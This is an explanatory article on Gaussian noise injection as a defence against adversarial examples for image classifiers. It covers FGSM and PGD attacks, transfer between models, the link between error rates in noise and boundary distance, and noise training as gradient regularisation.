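# Gaussian noise injection as a defence against adversarial examples, and its effect on their transfer between models

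## Adversarial examples, transfer attacks and the places noise can be added

Gaussian noise injection is one of the simplest defences proposed against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels them. The defender adds random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, to a model's inputs, internal values or weights. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that a change too faint for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The same altered image could also fool a second model that had not been used to make it, so an attacker does not need a copy of the model under attack. Adding noise to either model can change how often adversarial examples transfer between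 them.

Most of the research uses images. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that pixel values vary continuously, so attackers can apply gradient methods to them directly.

### Classifiers, gradients and small perturbations

An image classifier takes a list of n pixel values, usually scaled from 0 to 1, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the scores for image x fit the correct label y when the model has weights θ. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. The attacker uses the input gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel's value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, can also compute the input gradient with little extra computation.

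Two common measures of the size of a perturbation δ are the l2 norm, which is its ordinary length, √(Σδᵢ²), and the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The two can differ a lot. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an l∞ norm of 0.1 but an l2 norm of 2.8. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm.

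Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network (one whose units each output the largest of several linear functions).

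Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The projection Π moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from random points within the budget and repeatedly reached similar loss values, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do significantly better.

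Adversarial training puts adversarial examples, with their correct labels, into the training data and recomputes them as the model changes. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as the min-max problem of finding the weights that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget.

### Three kinds of attacker

A white-box attacker has full access to the target model, including its gradients, and can run FGSM or PGD on it directly. An attack is adaptive if its designer also knows which defence is in use and accounts for it. NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box setting, but experiments on noise often separate the two. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) calls the setting non-adaptive when the attacker has the network's weights but assumes that no defence is present.

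In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate model, without access to the target, and then submits it unchanged to the target. This is unrelated to transfer learning, which means reusing a trained model for a new task. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) covers transfer between quite different kinds of classifier and includes attacks on commercial systems hosted by Amazon and Google.

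An attacker who can only query the target sends it inputs and uses the outputs, which may be full class scores or just the predicted label, to craft adversarial examples. According to NIST, recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some attackers combine query and transfer attacks by using the target's outputs to train a surrogate model.

How much the attacker's access matters is clear from one of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained models. It classified 87.3% of CIFAR-10 correctly (a set of small colour photographs in ten classes). Under seven-step PGD with an l∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was:

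- 50.0% when the attack used the model's own gradients;
- 64.2% when the surrogate was an independently trained copy;
- 86.0% when the surrogate was a copy trained on ordinary images only.

Anyone who had tried only the last of these would have thought the model almost immune. The guiding principle in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) is therefore to assume that the attacker knows the defence completely. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to weaker attackers, but the reverse does not hold.

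Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the target misclassifies. Papers differ on whether they count inputs that the target already got wrong, which can account for much of the figure when the target is inaccurate. The formula in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts every wrong answer on an attacked image and subtracts nothing for errors on clean ones. The paper's benchmark uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and an l∞ budget of 16/255. Ten steps of iterated FGSM on a ResNet-50 surrogate succeeded 99.6% of the time on that network, 36.5% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% on a vision transformer, a quite different architecture. Single-step FGSM succeeded less often on the ResNet-50 (49.2%) but more often on VGG-16 (54.6%), so fooling the surrogate more reliably does not guarantee better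 transfer.

### Where the noise enters

One formula covers most of the options. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, write it as

ṽ = v + α · η, with η drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation σ

where v can be an input pixel, an activation (a value that one layer passes to the next) or a weight. In their method σ matches the spread of the values receiving the noise, and training sets the scale α. Most other defenders fix the noise level by hand, and there is a reason to. When Rakin and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way with noise on its weights, α shrank to below 0.01 in every layer, because noise makes the training data harder to fit. The resulting network had 0% accuracy under PGD. Adversarial training kept the noise substantial in several of the early layers.

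The defender also has to choose when to add noise. The main options are:

- Training inputs only. Noise training, or Gaussian data augmentation, adds noise to the training images and keeps their labels. The finished model then makes predictions without noise.
- Test inputs. The defender adds noise to each image just before classifying it, possibly with a model that has never encountered noise before.
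- Activations. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, put a noise layer before every convolution, in training and at test time.
- Weights. Each prediction uses a slightly different copy of the network.

The effect of adding noise at test time depends on whether the network was trained with it. When Liu and colleagues added noise layers to a conventionally trained network at test time, its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell to about 20%. Dziedzic and Krishnan found something similar when they added noise to the weights at test time. Noise of σ = 0.01 did not improve robustness, and σ = 0.02 reduced the network to random guessing unless it had been trained with the noise.

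Robustness also depends on which layer receives the noise. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added independent noise of equal variance to one layer of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, then retrained the layers after it. Under a self-tuning version of PGD with ε = 0.10, accuracy was 50% with the noise at the first convolutional layer and 26% with the same variance at the second.

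A prediction can use one draw of noise or many. With one draw, the same image may get different labels on different runs. Liu and colleagues averaged the class probabilities over several draws and found that the benefit levelled off at around ten. A smoothed classifier predicts the most frequent class over a large number of noisy copies of the input, which makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain l2 size changes the prediction.

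### What the first papers found

Szegedy and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest l2 perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. They reported its size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which can be compared directly with the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. They then tested each network's adversarial examples on the other networks. The table shows some of the error rates on MNIST training images. These rates include errors the networks make on the unperturbed images, which are 6.7% for the linear classifier and zero for the two networks with hidden layers.

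| Source of the distortion | Size per pixel | Error, linear classifier | Error, 100-100-10 network | Error, 200-200-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for the linear classifier | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Made for the 100-100-10 network | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% |
| Made for the 200-200-10 network | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 0.3 | 15.6% | 5% | 4.3% |

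Random noise is a much weaker attack than deliberate distortion. A deliberate distortion of about 0.06 always fooled the network it was designed for, while noise of σ = 0.1 never fooled either hidden-layer network. Even at σ = 1, where a person can hardly read the digits, accuracy was 51%.

Adversarial examples transferred rather weakly between these networks, and part of the reason seems to be that the optimiser had made the perturbations as small as it could. A second experiment supports this. Szegedy and colleagues split the training set into halves and trained networks on each, all with test errors of about 2%. Test images altered to fool a network trained on one half gave a 26.2% error rate on a network with a different architecture trained on the same half, and 5.9% on a network with the same architecture trained on the other half. Scaling the perturbations up to a size of 0.1, without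 changing their direction, raised those figures to 98% and 43%. Gaussian noise of the same size left every network's error rate below 3%.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in small pockets of input space that random sampling would rarely hit. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that adversarial examples fill broad regions, and that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches.

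Their argument starts from a linear model, whose output is the dot product w·x of weights and pixels. A perturbation η changes the output by w·η. FGSM matches the sign of every weight, so if the n weights have average magnitude m, the output moves by εmn. If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random, the output change averages zero, and its typical size is about εm√n when the weights have similar magnitudes. On MNIST, the random change is about 28 times smaller than the change from FGSM.

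The same arithmetic explains why Goodfellow and colleagues called zero-mean noise "very inefficient" as a training signal. Most noisy copies of an image are barely harder to classify than the original, and some are easier. Adversarial training instead generates difficult copies directly.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compares noise with adversarial training, using a maxout network on MNIST at ε = 0.25. Without any defence, the network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random shifts of ±ε per pixel gave 86.2%, and training with noise spread uniformly between −ε and ε gave 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced the rate to 17.9%. Neither kind of noise was Gaussian, but the dot-product argument applies to any noise that is independent across pixels and averages zero.

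Adversarial examples computed on the undefended network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than FGSM examples computed from its own gradients (17.9%). The adversarially trained network was therefore more vulnerable than the 17.9% figure suggests. In the other direction, examples computed on the adversarially trained network fooled the undefended one 40.9% of the time.

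The broader claim that networks fail because they are too linear has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports tests in which an image and its FGSM counterpart lay in different linear regions of the network, with more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The point about noise requires only that the gradient be a fair guide to the loss close to the image.

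Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried adding noise at test time as a defence. If adversarial examples sit in small pockets, random noise should move them out. They computed examples that fooled MNIST networks at least 99% of the time, added Gaussian noise and averaged the predictions over 20 runs. On a convolutional network, noise with σ = 0.1 at the input and all hidden layers recovered more than 35% of the adversarial examples and slightly reduced clean accuracy. Blurring the images worked better, recovering more than half. No amount of noise or blur brought the error down to its level on clean images, and Gu and Rigazio concluded that the blind spots were "relatively large". The attack was also easy to defend against, because the examples were computed before the noise was added.

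A separate network that learned to remove adversarial perturbations recovered at least 90% of the adversarial examples. But attacks on the cleaning network and the classifier together needed even smaller perturbations than attacks on the classifier alone.

Gu and Rigazio also tried noise during training, and their result looks a little better than Goodfellow and colleagues' controls would suggest. For one network, the average distortion needed to fool it rose from 0.087 to 0.095 with noise of σ = 0.1 on the inputs, and to 0.099 with noise on the hidden layers as well. Test error rose from 1.65% to 1.8% and 2.0% respectively. The two papers are compatible, because noise training can push the decision boundary outward a little and still leave a network defenceless against a perturbation budget as large as 0.25.

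### A poor attack and a possible defence

Later theory confirmed that random noise is a weak attack. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, showed that for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, the random noise needed to change the label scales as √d times the distance to the decision boundary, where d is the number of input values. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, √d is about 388.

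It is not obvious why noise that does so little harm to a clean image should correct the classification of an altered one. If an adversarial example lies just beyond a flat boundary, Gaussian noise is as likely to push it further in as to push it back. More than half of the draws therefore leave it on the wrong side, and averaging over many draws only makes the wrong answer more stable. Noise at test time could help if the region of wrong answers is small or curved enough for a random step to leave it. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) models this region as a sphere and estimates the chance that noise carries the image outside. Otherwise the benefit must come from elsewhere, such as a boundary that moves during training or gradients that no longer lead the attacker to an example that works on the target.

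## How errors under random noise predict the distance to an adversarial example

If a classifier's decision boundary is flat near an image, the share of noisy copies it gets wrong exactly determines the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this relation to argue that adversarial examples lie about as close to ordinary images as one should expect from networks' error rates in noise. The relation holds fairly well for several real networks but fails badly for at least one.

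### Distant noise, nearby boundary

When a defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image with n input values, the image moves by a distance close to σ√n, because the square of each random number averages σ² and the squared length of the noise vector therefore averages nσ². For large n, this distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ, so noisy copies of an image lie almost exactly on a sphere of radius σ√n around it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 moves it by about 5.54, with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

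Very little of that movement is in any one direction. If we choose a direction before drawing the noise, the noise's component along it is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however large n is. The noisy CIFAR-10 image has moved 5.54 overall, but typically only about 0.1 towards or away from a given plane.

Now suppose that the boundary is a plane at distance d from the image. A noisy copy crosses it when the component perpendicular to the plane exceeds d. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The error rate in noise, μ, is then

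μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half, so the minus sign makes d positive. The formula assumes that the classifier classifies the clean image correctly and that noise never changes the correct label.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the image. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, typical noise has a length of about 5.5, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is. In three dimensions, typical noise would have a length of only 0.17, and the error would be farther away than most noisy copies.

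| Error rate in noise | Boundary distance, in units of σ | Boundary distance at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 0.60 |

With more than two classes, several boundaries may surround an image, and crossing any of them is an error. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derived the exact probability of error for any number of flat boundaries. It depends on the angles between the boundaries, because a noisy copy can be on the wrong side of two at once. The extra boundaries change the estimated distance only modestly. If a ten-class model with flat boundaries misclassifies 1% of an image's noisy copies, the nearest boundary is between 2.33σ away (if that boundary accounts for every error) and 3.06σ away (if nine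 boundaries share the errors equally).

### What holds for any classifier

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a 1975 result of Christer Borell, gives a similar formula that bounds a different distance and assumes nothing about the shape of the boundary.

Take any set of errors, and suppose that noise around an image lands in it with probability μ, below one half. The inequality concerns how fast the set grows if we widen it by ε in every direction. The widened set has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). Once this reaches one half, at least half of all noisy copies lie within ε of an error, and so

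median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The two sides are equal when the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane. Among sets with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space grows the least when widened, much as a circle has the smallest perimeter for its area. So among classifiers with the same error rate in noise, those with flat boundaries keep noisy images farthest from errors.

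The distance in this theorem is measured from noisy images, and the theorem does not limit how far the clean image may be from an error. A classifier could, in an extreme case, be right about everything within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong about everything beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would land beyond that distance, so the error rate in noise would be about 1%. Half of the noisy copies would lie within about 0.17 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest one. Conversely, a tiny pocket of errors right beside the clean image would add almost nothing to the error rate in noise.

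Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the theoretical limit. For each test image, they made 1,000 noisy copies, ran 200 steps of PGD from each, and took the median distance to an error. These distances were close to the limit, so the networks would have to make fewer errors in noise for noisy images to be much farther from an error.

Other researchers have applied similar arguments to the distribution of natural images. If these arguments hold, they limit the robustness of any imperfect classifier. This is a stronger claim, and it is harder to check because nobody has a formula for that distribution. Measurements in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) suggest that this limit is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, so more robust ones may be possible.

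### Testing the prediction on clean images

An attacker usually starts from a clean image, so the half-space formula matters more for defence than the theorem. Ford and colleagues tested the formula on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. For each dataset, one network was trained normally and one was trained with noise. The third CIFAR-10 network was Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model.

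For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error in the l2 norm. If the decision boundary were flat, this error would be at a distance of 2.33 times that noise level, and most of the plotted results were close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

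The agreement is a little less precise than it sounds. Each plotted point shows the medians for 50 images, so individual images may fit less well. The search also stopped at a distance of 1, so it could not find errors farther away. When PGD does find an error, there may still be a closer one.

In one of their ImageNet examples, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, which is reasonably close to the 0.189 found by an attack aimed at that label. But an attack free to choose any wrong label found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024, about ten times closer than the predicted poodle error.

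The clearest exception is Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST model. It resists small l∞ perturbations much better than an ordinarily trained model, but Ford and colleagues found that it makes more errors in noise, although the half-space picture implies it should make fewer. Its accuracy was 78.2% under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinarily trained model, and 27.5% against 81.4% under "pepper" noise, which blacks out random pixels.

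The likely reason is that the model learned to threshold its input. MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, so if a network rounds each pixel at, say, 0.5, changing every pixel by 0.3 has almost no effect. But Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of pixels across the threshold. Thresholding is highly nonlinear, and it protects the model against one kind of perturbation while leaving it weaker against others.

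### How flat the boundaries are

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already worked out how much a decision boundary can curve while the flat approximation still holds. To measure curvature at a point on the boundary, they fitted the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays inside one class's region. The curvature is one over the ball's radius, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. If the curvature is small enough, the √n factor between the distance to the boundary and the size of the random noise needed to change a label holds for nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones.

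They also considered a mix of random noise and deliberate attack, in which the attacker picks the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor then falls to √(n/m). An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times longer than an unrestricted attacker's, which may still be too faint to notice. A classifier that withstands pure noise can therefore fail when the noise has even a small adversarial component.

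The prediction was accurate for four convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In subspaces with between 1% and 100% of the dimensions, the measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. The theorem behind the prediction applies under much more restrictive conditions. It requires the curvature multiplied by the boundary distance to be at most about 0.2m/n, which is roughly one millionth for a single random direction and an ImageNet photograph. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries rather than measuring their curvature in full. The slices looked nearly flat except where boundaries between different pairs of classes met. The measured distances are better evidence than the theorem that the boundaries are nearly flat.

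Franceschi relaxed the condition to let the boundary wiggle near its closest point to the input, as long as it stays between two parallel planes. The predicted distance becomes less precise as the gap between the planes widens. The result also covers Gaussian noise that is correlated across pixels. The relevant quantity is then the noise's standard deviation perpendicular to the boundary, so noise concentrated in that direction changes the label at a much lower total strength.

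More recent measurements support the flat picture in most directions, but not all. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, with a bias towards negative curvature. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature directly on CIFAR-10 networks and found it much smaller in random subspaces than in subspaces built from adversarial directions. For ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature tended to be negative, meaning the boundary bends away from the image. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

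Paiton and colleagues also searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. The distance to the boundary rose slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, which is evidence against the small pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed.

Even slight curvature in the boundary can change the error rate under noise, because a noisy copy moves a little in every direction at once. To a second-order approximation, the curvature has the same effect as shifting a flat boundary by σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1, an average curvature of 0.01 gives a shift of 0.15, about two-thirds of the 0.23 distance in Ford and colleagues' example. If the curvature is negative, noisy copies cross the boundary less often than they would cross a flat one at the same distance. The half-space formula then overestimates the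 boundary distance, and adversarial examples are closer than it predicts. Ford and colleagues' ordinary networks still lay near the predicted line, so the shift was probably small at the noise levels where those networks reached 1% error.

Since the shift grows with σ², the formula should work best at low noise levels. Han and colleagues found this pattern when they predicted each network's error rate from a linear approximation around the image and compared it with the measured rate over 10,000 noisy copies. The predictions were accurate at low σ and got worse as σ rose, but they stayed accurate up to higher noise levels for networks trained to have small input gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) offers an explanation. On ImageNet, the loss of robustly trained models was closer to linear around each image, with a linearity error about a hundred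 times smaller than an ordinary model's.

### Can noise reveal nearby adversarial examples?

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, start from the same geometry and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They consider noise spread uniformly through a ball of radius r, and a flat boundary at distance d. The chance that a random draw crosses the boundary is at most

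½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2),

which falls exponentially as n grows. Sutton and colleagues conclude that methods which use random noise to detect adversarial examples, or to certify that there are none, need exponentially many samples.

This result is consistent with the half-space formula, which does not contain n, because it fixes the total length r of the noise rather than σ. If r stays the same while n grows, each pixel receives less noise. If σ stays the same, r grows as σ√n and the bound approaches ½exp(−d²/2σ²), which does not depend on n either. Finding an error therefore takes exponentially many samples when the total length is fixed. With σ fixed at a level that gives 1% error, about one draw in a hundred produces an error.

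Their experiments show how easily noise can miss a nearby error. They trained a separate network to tell apart each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and a gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each vulnerable image, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball. When the ball's radius was five times the length of the adversarial perturbation, only 2.6% of these images changed label under any of the 2,000 draws. At ten times the length, 41% did. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figure at ten times the length was 2.5%.

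If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, fewer than one image in 10,000 would have changed label, nonetheless far below the 41%. The attack may have missed closer errors, because it searched along only one direction per image. Otherwise, the boundaries must bend towards the image in many directions, the reverse of what Paiton and colleagues found on average.

Ford and colleagues described errors in noise and adversarial examples as manifestations of the same phenomenon, but this does not extend to ordinary test errors. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built an artificial visual task with a known boundary between classes. With practically unlimited training data, ordinary mistakes clustered near that boundary, on images that people also find harder. Adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes.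 A network that makes few errors on clean images may therefore still have adversarial examples near most of those images.

### What this means for a defender

If the decision boundary is nearly linear, a defender who wants to push it outward has to greatly reduce errors under large noise. At a fixed noise level, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the boundary distance. Keeping the error rate low at a higher noise level helps more, because the distance is proportional to σ. For ImageNet, Ford and colleagues calculated that a boundary distance of 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ even at σ = 0.6. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by sampling, and a perturbation of length 5 is still almost invisible in an ImageNet photograph.

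High average accuracy in noise can also be misleading, because the formula applies to each image separately. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.1 and tested it at the same noise level. About 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. If the boundary is flat, that rate means there is an error within about 0.31 of the image.

A model may also give up very little performance on clean inputs to do well in noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses linear regression with Gaussian inputs and finds that the drop in performance from resisting most random perturbations, though not all, shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, but the drop from resisting the worst perturbation does not.

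Ford and colleagues suggest using accuracy in noise as a quick check on proposed defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, which earlier work had shown to obstruct gradient-based attacks without removing the nearby errors. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Failing this check is a useful warning sign, but the adversarially trained MNIST model would also fail it, despite being more robust to small l∞ perturbations.

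A low error rate in noise guarantees that the nearest adversarial example is far from the clean image only if the decision boundary is nearly flat. A smoothed classifier avoids this assumption by averaging a base classifier's predictions over the noise, and the formula for its certified radius is similar to the one for the distance to a flat boundary.

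## Training on noisy inputs

Training a network on inputs with added Gaussian noise directly reduces its errors on noisy inputs. If the decision boundary is close to flat, this should also move the nearest adversarial example farther away. Noise training does increase that distance, but by much less than adversarial training.

### The procedure

1. Choose a noise level σ, either one value for the whole of training or a new value for each image.
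2. Draw an independent Gaussian number for every pixel and add it to the image. Some defenders then clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Keep the original label.
4. Compute the loss on the noisy image and change the weights to lower it, as in ordinary training.
5. Draw new noise the next time the same image comes up.

Over many rounds, this approximately minimises the loss averaged over both the training images and the noise ξ:

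minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_ξ [ L(θ, x + ξ, y) ]

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed this objective as a defence. They approximated the inner average with ten noisy copies of each image, using σ = 0.3 on MNIST and σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Ford and colleagues instead drew σ for each image uniformly between zero and an upper limit. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, started from a trained network and added noise to only half of each batch to keep the network accurate on clean images.

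Training on noisy inputs adds almost no computation because it only requires drawing random numbers, whereas adversarial training with seven-step PGD needs seven extra gradient computations per batch. It also doesn't require the defender to guess which attack to train against. Noise training is the usual way to prepare a base model for a smoothed classifier.

### What the noise adds to the loss

For small noise, a second-order Taylor expansion shows what the average loss contains. Around an image x,

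L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + ξ·∇ₓL + ½ ξᵀHξ

where H, the input Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient term averages to zero because the noise is as likely to go up as down. In the last term, products of noise at two different pixels also average to zero, and the square of the noise at each pixel averages σ². That leaves

E[L(x + ξ)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) · tr(H).

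The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels. It is large if the loss curves steeply upwards around the image.

Goodfellow and colleagues found zero-mean noise very inefficient because its first-order effect on the loss averages to zero. To first order, an FGSM step raises the loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so training on FGSM examples penalises the gradient directly, while noise training penalises it only through the curvature.

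It is not obvious that it penalises the gradient at all, because the trace can be negative, and minimising it could then favour a loss that bends downwards. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, resolved this for small noise. For the squared-error loss ½Σₖ(yₖ − tₖ)², with outputs yₖ and targets tₖ, the trace splits into two parts:

tr(H) = Σₖ ‖∇ₓyₖ‖² + Σₖ (yₖ − tₖ) · tr(∇²ₓyₖ)

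The first part is the squared input gradient of the outputs, which is never negative. The second part can have either sign, but it disappears at the minimum because the best output for an input is the average target for that input. The errors yₖ − tₖ then average to zero, up to a correction of order σ² that the expansion ignores. Bishop concluded that training with small noise has the same minimum as training without noise but with an added penalty of σ²/2 times the squared gradient. This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, an older technique for keeping fitted functions smooth. The argument assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the average target.

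Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct class. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the penalty for this loss, in a more general setting with noise on every layer except the last. With noise on the input alone, it is

(σ²/2) · tr(JᵀMJ)

where J holds the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the pixels and M holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. M depends only on the predicted probabilities pₖ, and a little algebra turns the penalty into

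(σ²/2) · Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, k)‖².

This is the squared input gradient of the loss, averaged over the labels k and weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. So, to second order, noise training penalises the gradient that FGSM and PGD use.

The size of this penalty depends on the model's confidence. For a two-class linear classifier with weights w and predicted probability p, the penalty is (σ²/2) · p(1 − p)‖w‖². It is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, so a network can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident as well as by flattening its scores. The expansion is also of little use for large noise, which moves some copies across the decision boundary, where a confident answer is wrong and the loss is high. Many networks are also piecewise linear, and noise of a practical size moves an image through many linear pieces, which a local expansion doesn't account for.

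Camuto and colleagues compared the penalty with the higher-order terms that the expansion leaves out. In six-layer networks with noise on every layer except the output, the penalty was larger than all those terms combined throughout the first 100 training steps. They also trained networks on photographs of house numbers with the penalty in place of the noise, and the test loss followed a similar course to that of networks trained with noise. These checks cover the start of training better than the end, when the network is furthest from its simple initial state.

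### How the trained model differs

The first expected effect of training on noisy inputs is a flatter loss. Zantedeschi and colleagues measured flatness on MNIST by averaging the length of the loss gradient over the test images. The average was 0.0609 for an undefended convolutional network and 0.0244 for the same network after noise training. Training on FGSM examples gave 0.0748, slightly worse than no defence.

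However, a small loss gradient can also result from high confidence. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the score difference, where p is the probability of the correct class. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the loss gradient ten times smaller even if the gradient of the score difference stays the same. This probably explains some of the high gradient, 0.2289, with label smoothing, which trains a network towards a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1. A variant of noise training with capped activations had a gradient of 0.0753, three times that of plain noise training, yet fooling it took slightly larger perturbations.

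The second expected change is lower confidence away from the data. Zantedeschi and colleagues argued that Gaussian noise makes a model's confidence fall gradually as an input moves away from a training example, and plotted this for two-dimensional toy data at σ = 0.3. The training objective supports a narrower claim, because every noisy copy keeps its original label at full weight however far it has moved. The best prediction is therefore uncertain only where copies from different classes overlap.

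Suppose that two training images with different labels lie a distance D apart, with no others nearby. At a point that is a distance s from the midpoint towards the first image, the classifier with the lowest average loss gives the first label a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−Ds/σ²)).

With D = 10 and σ = 0.3, confidence drops below 95% only within about 0.03 of the midpoint, and it keeps rising beyond either image. The toy classes were close enough together to overlap widely, but classes of images are usually much farther apart relative to σ.

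The same idealised classifier would put its boundary halfway between the two images, at a distance of 5 from each. Real noise-trained networks have adversarial examples much closer than that to the original images. Noisy copies sample only a tiny part of the space around each image, and the loss does not determine how the network behaves in the rest.

Training on noisy inputs moves the decision boundary outward to some extent. Zantedeschi and colleagues enlarged an FGSM perturbation in small steps until the prediction changed. Noise training raised the average size of the perturbation needed, relative to the length of the image vector, from 0.202 to 0.440. It also raised accuracy under the FGSM attack from 52.07% to 73.96%, while training on FGSM examples gave 56.44%.

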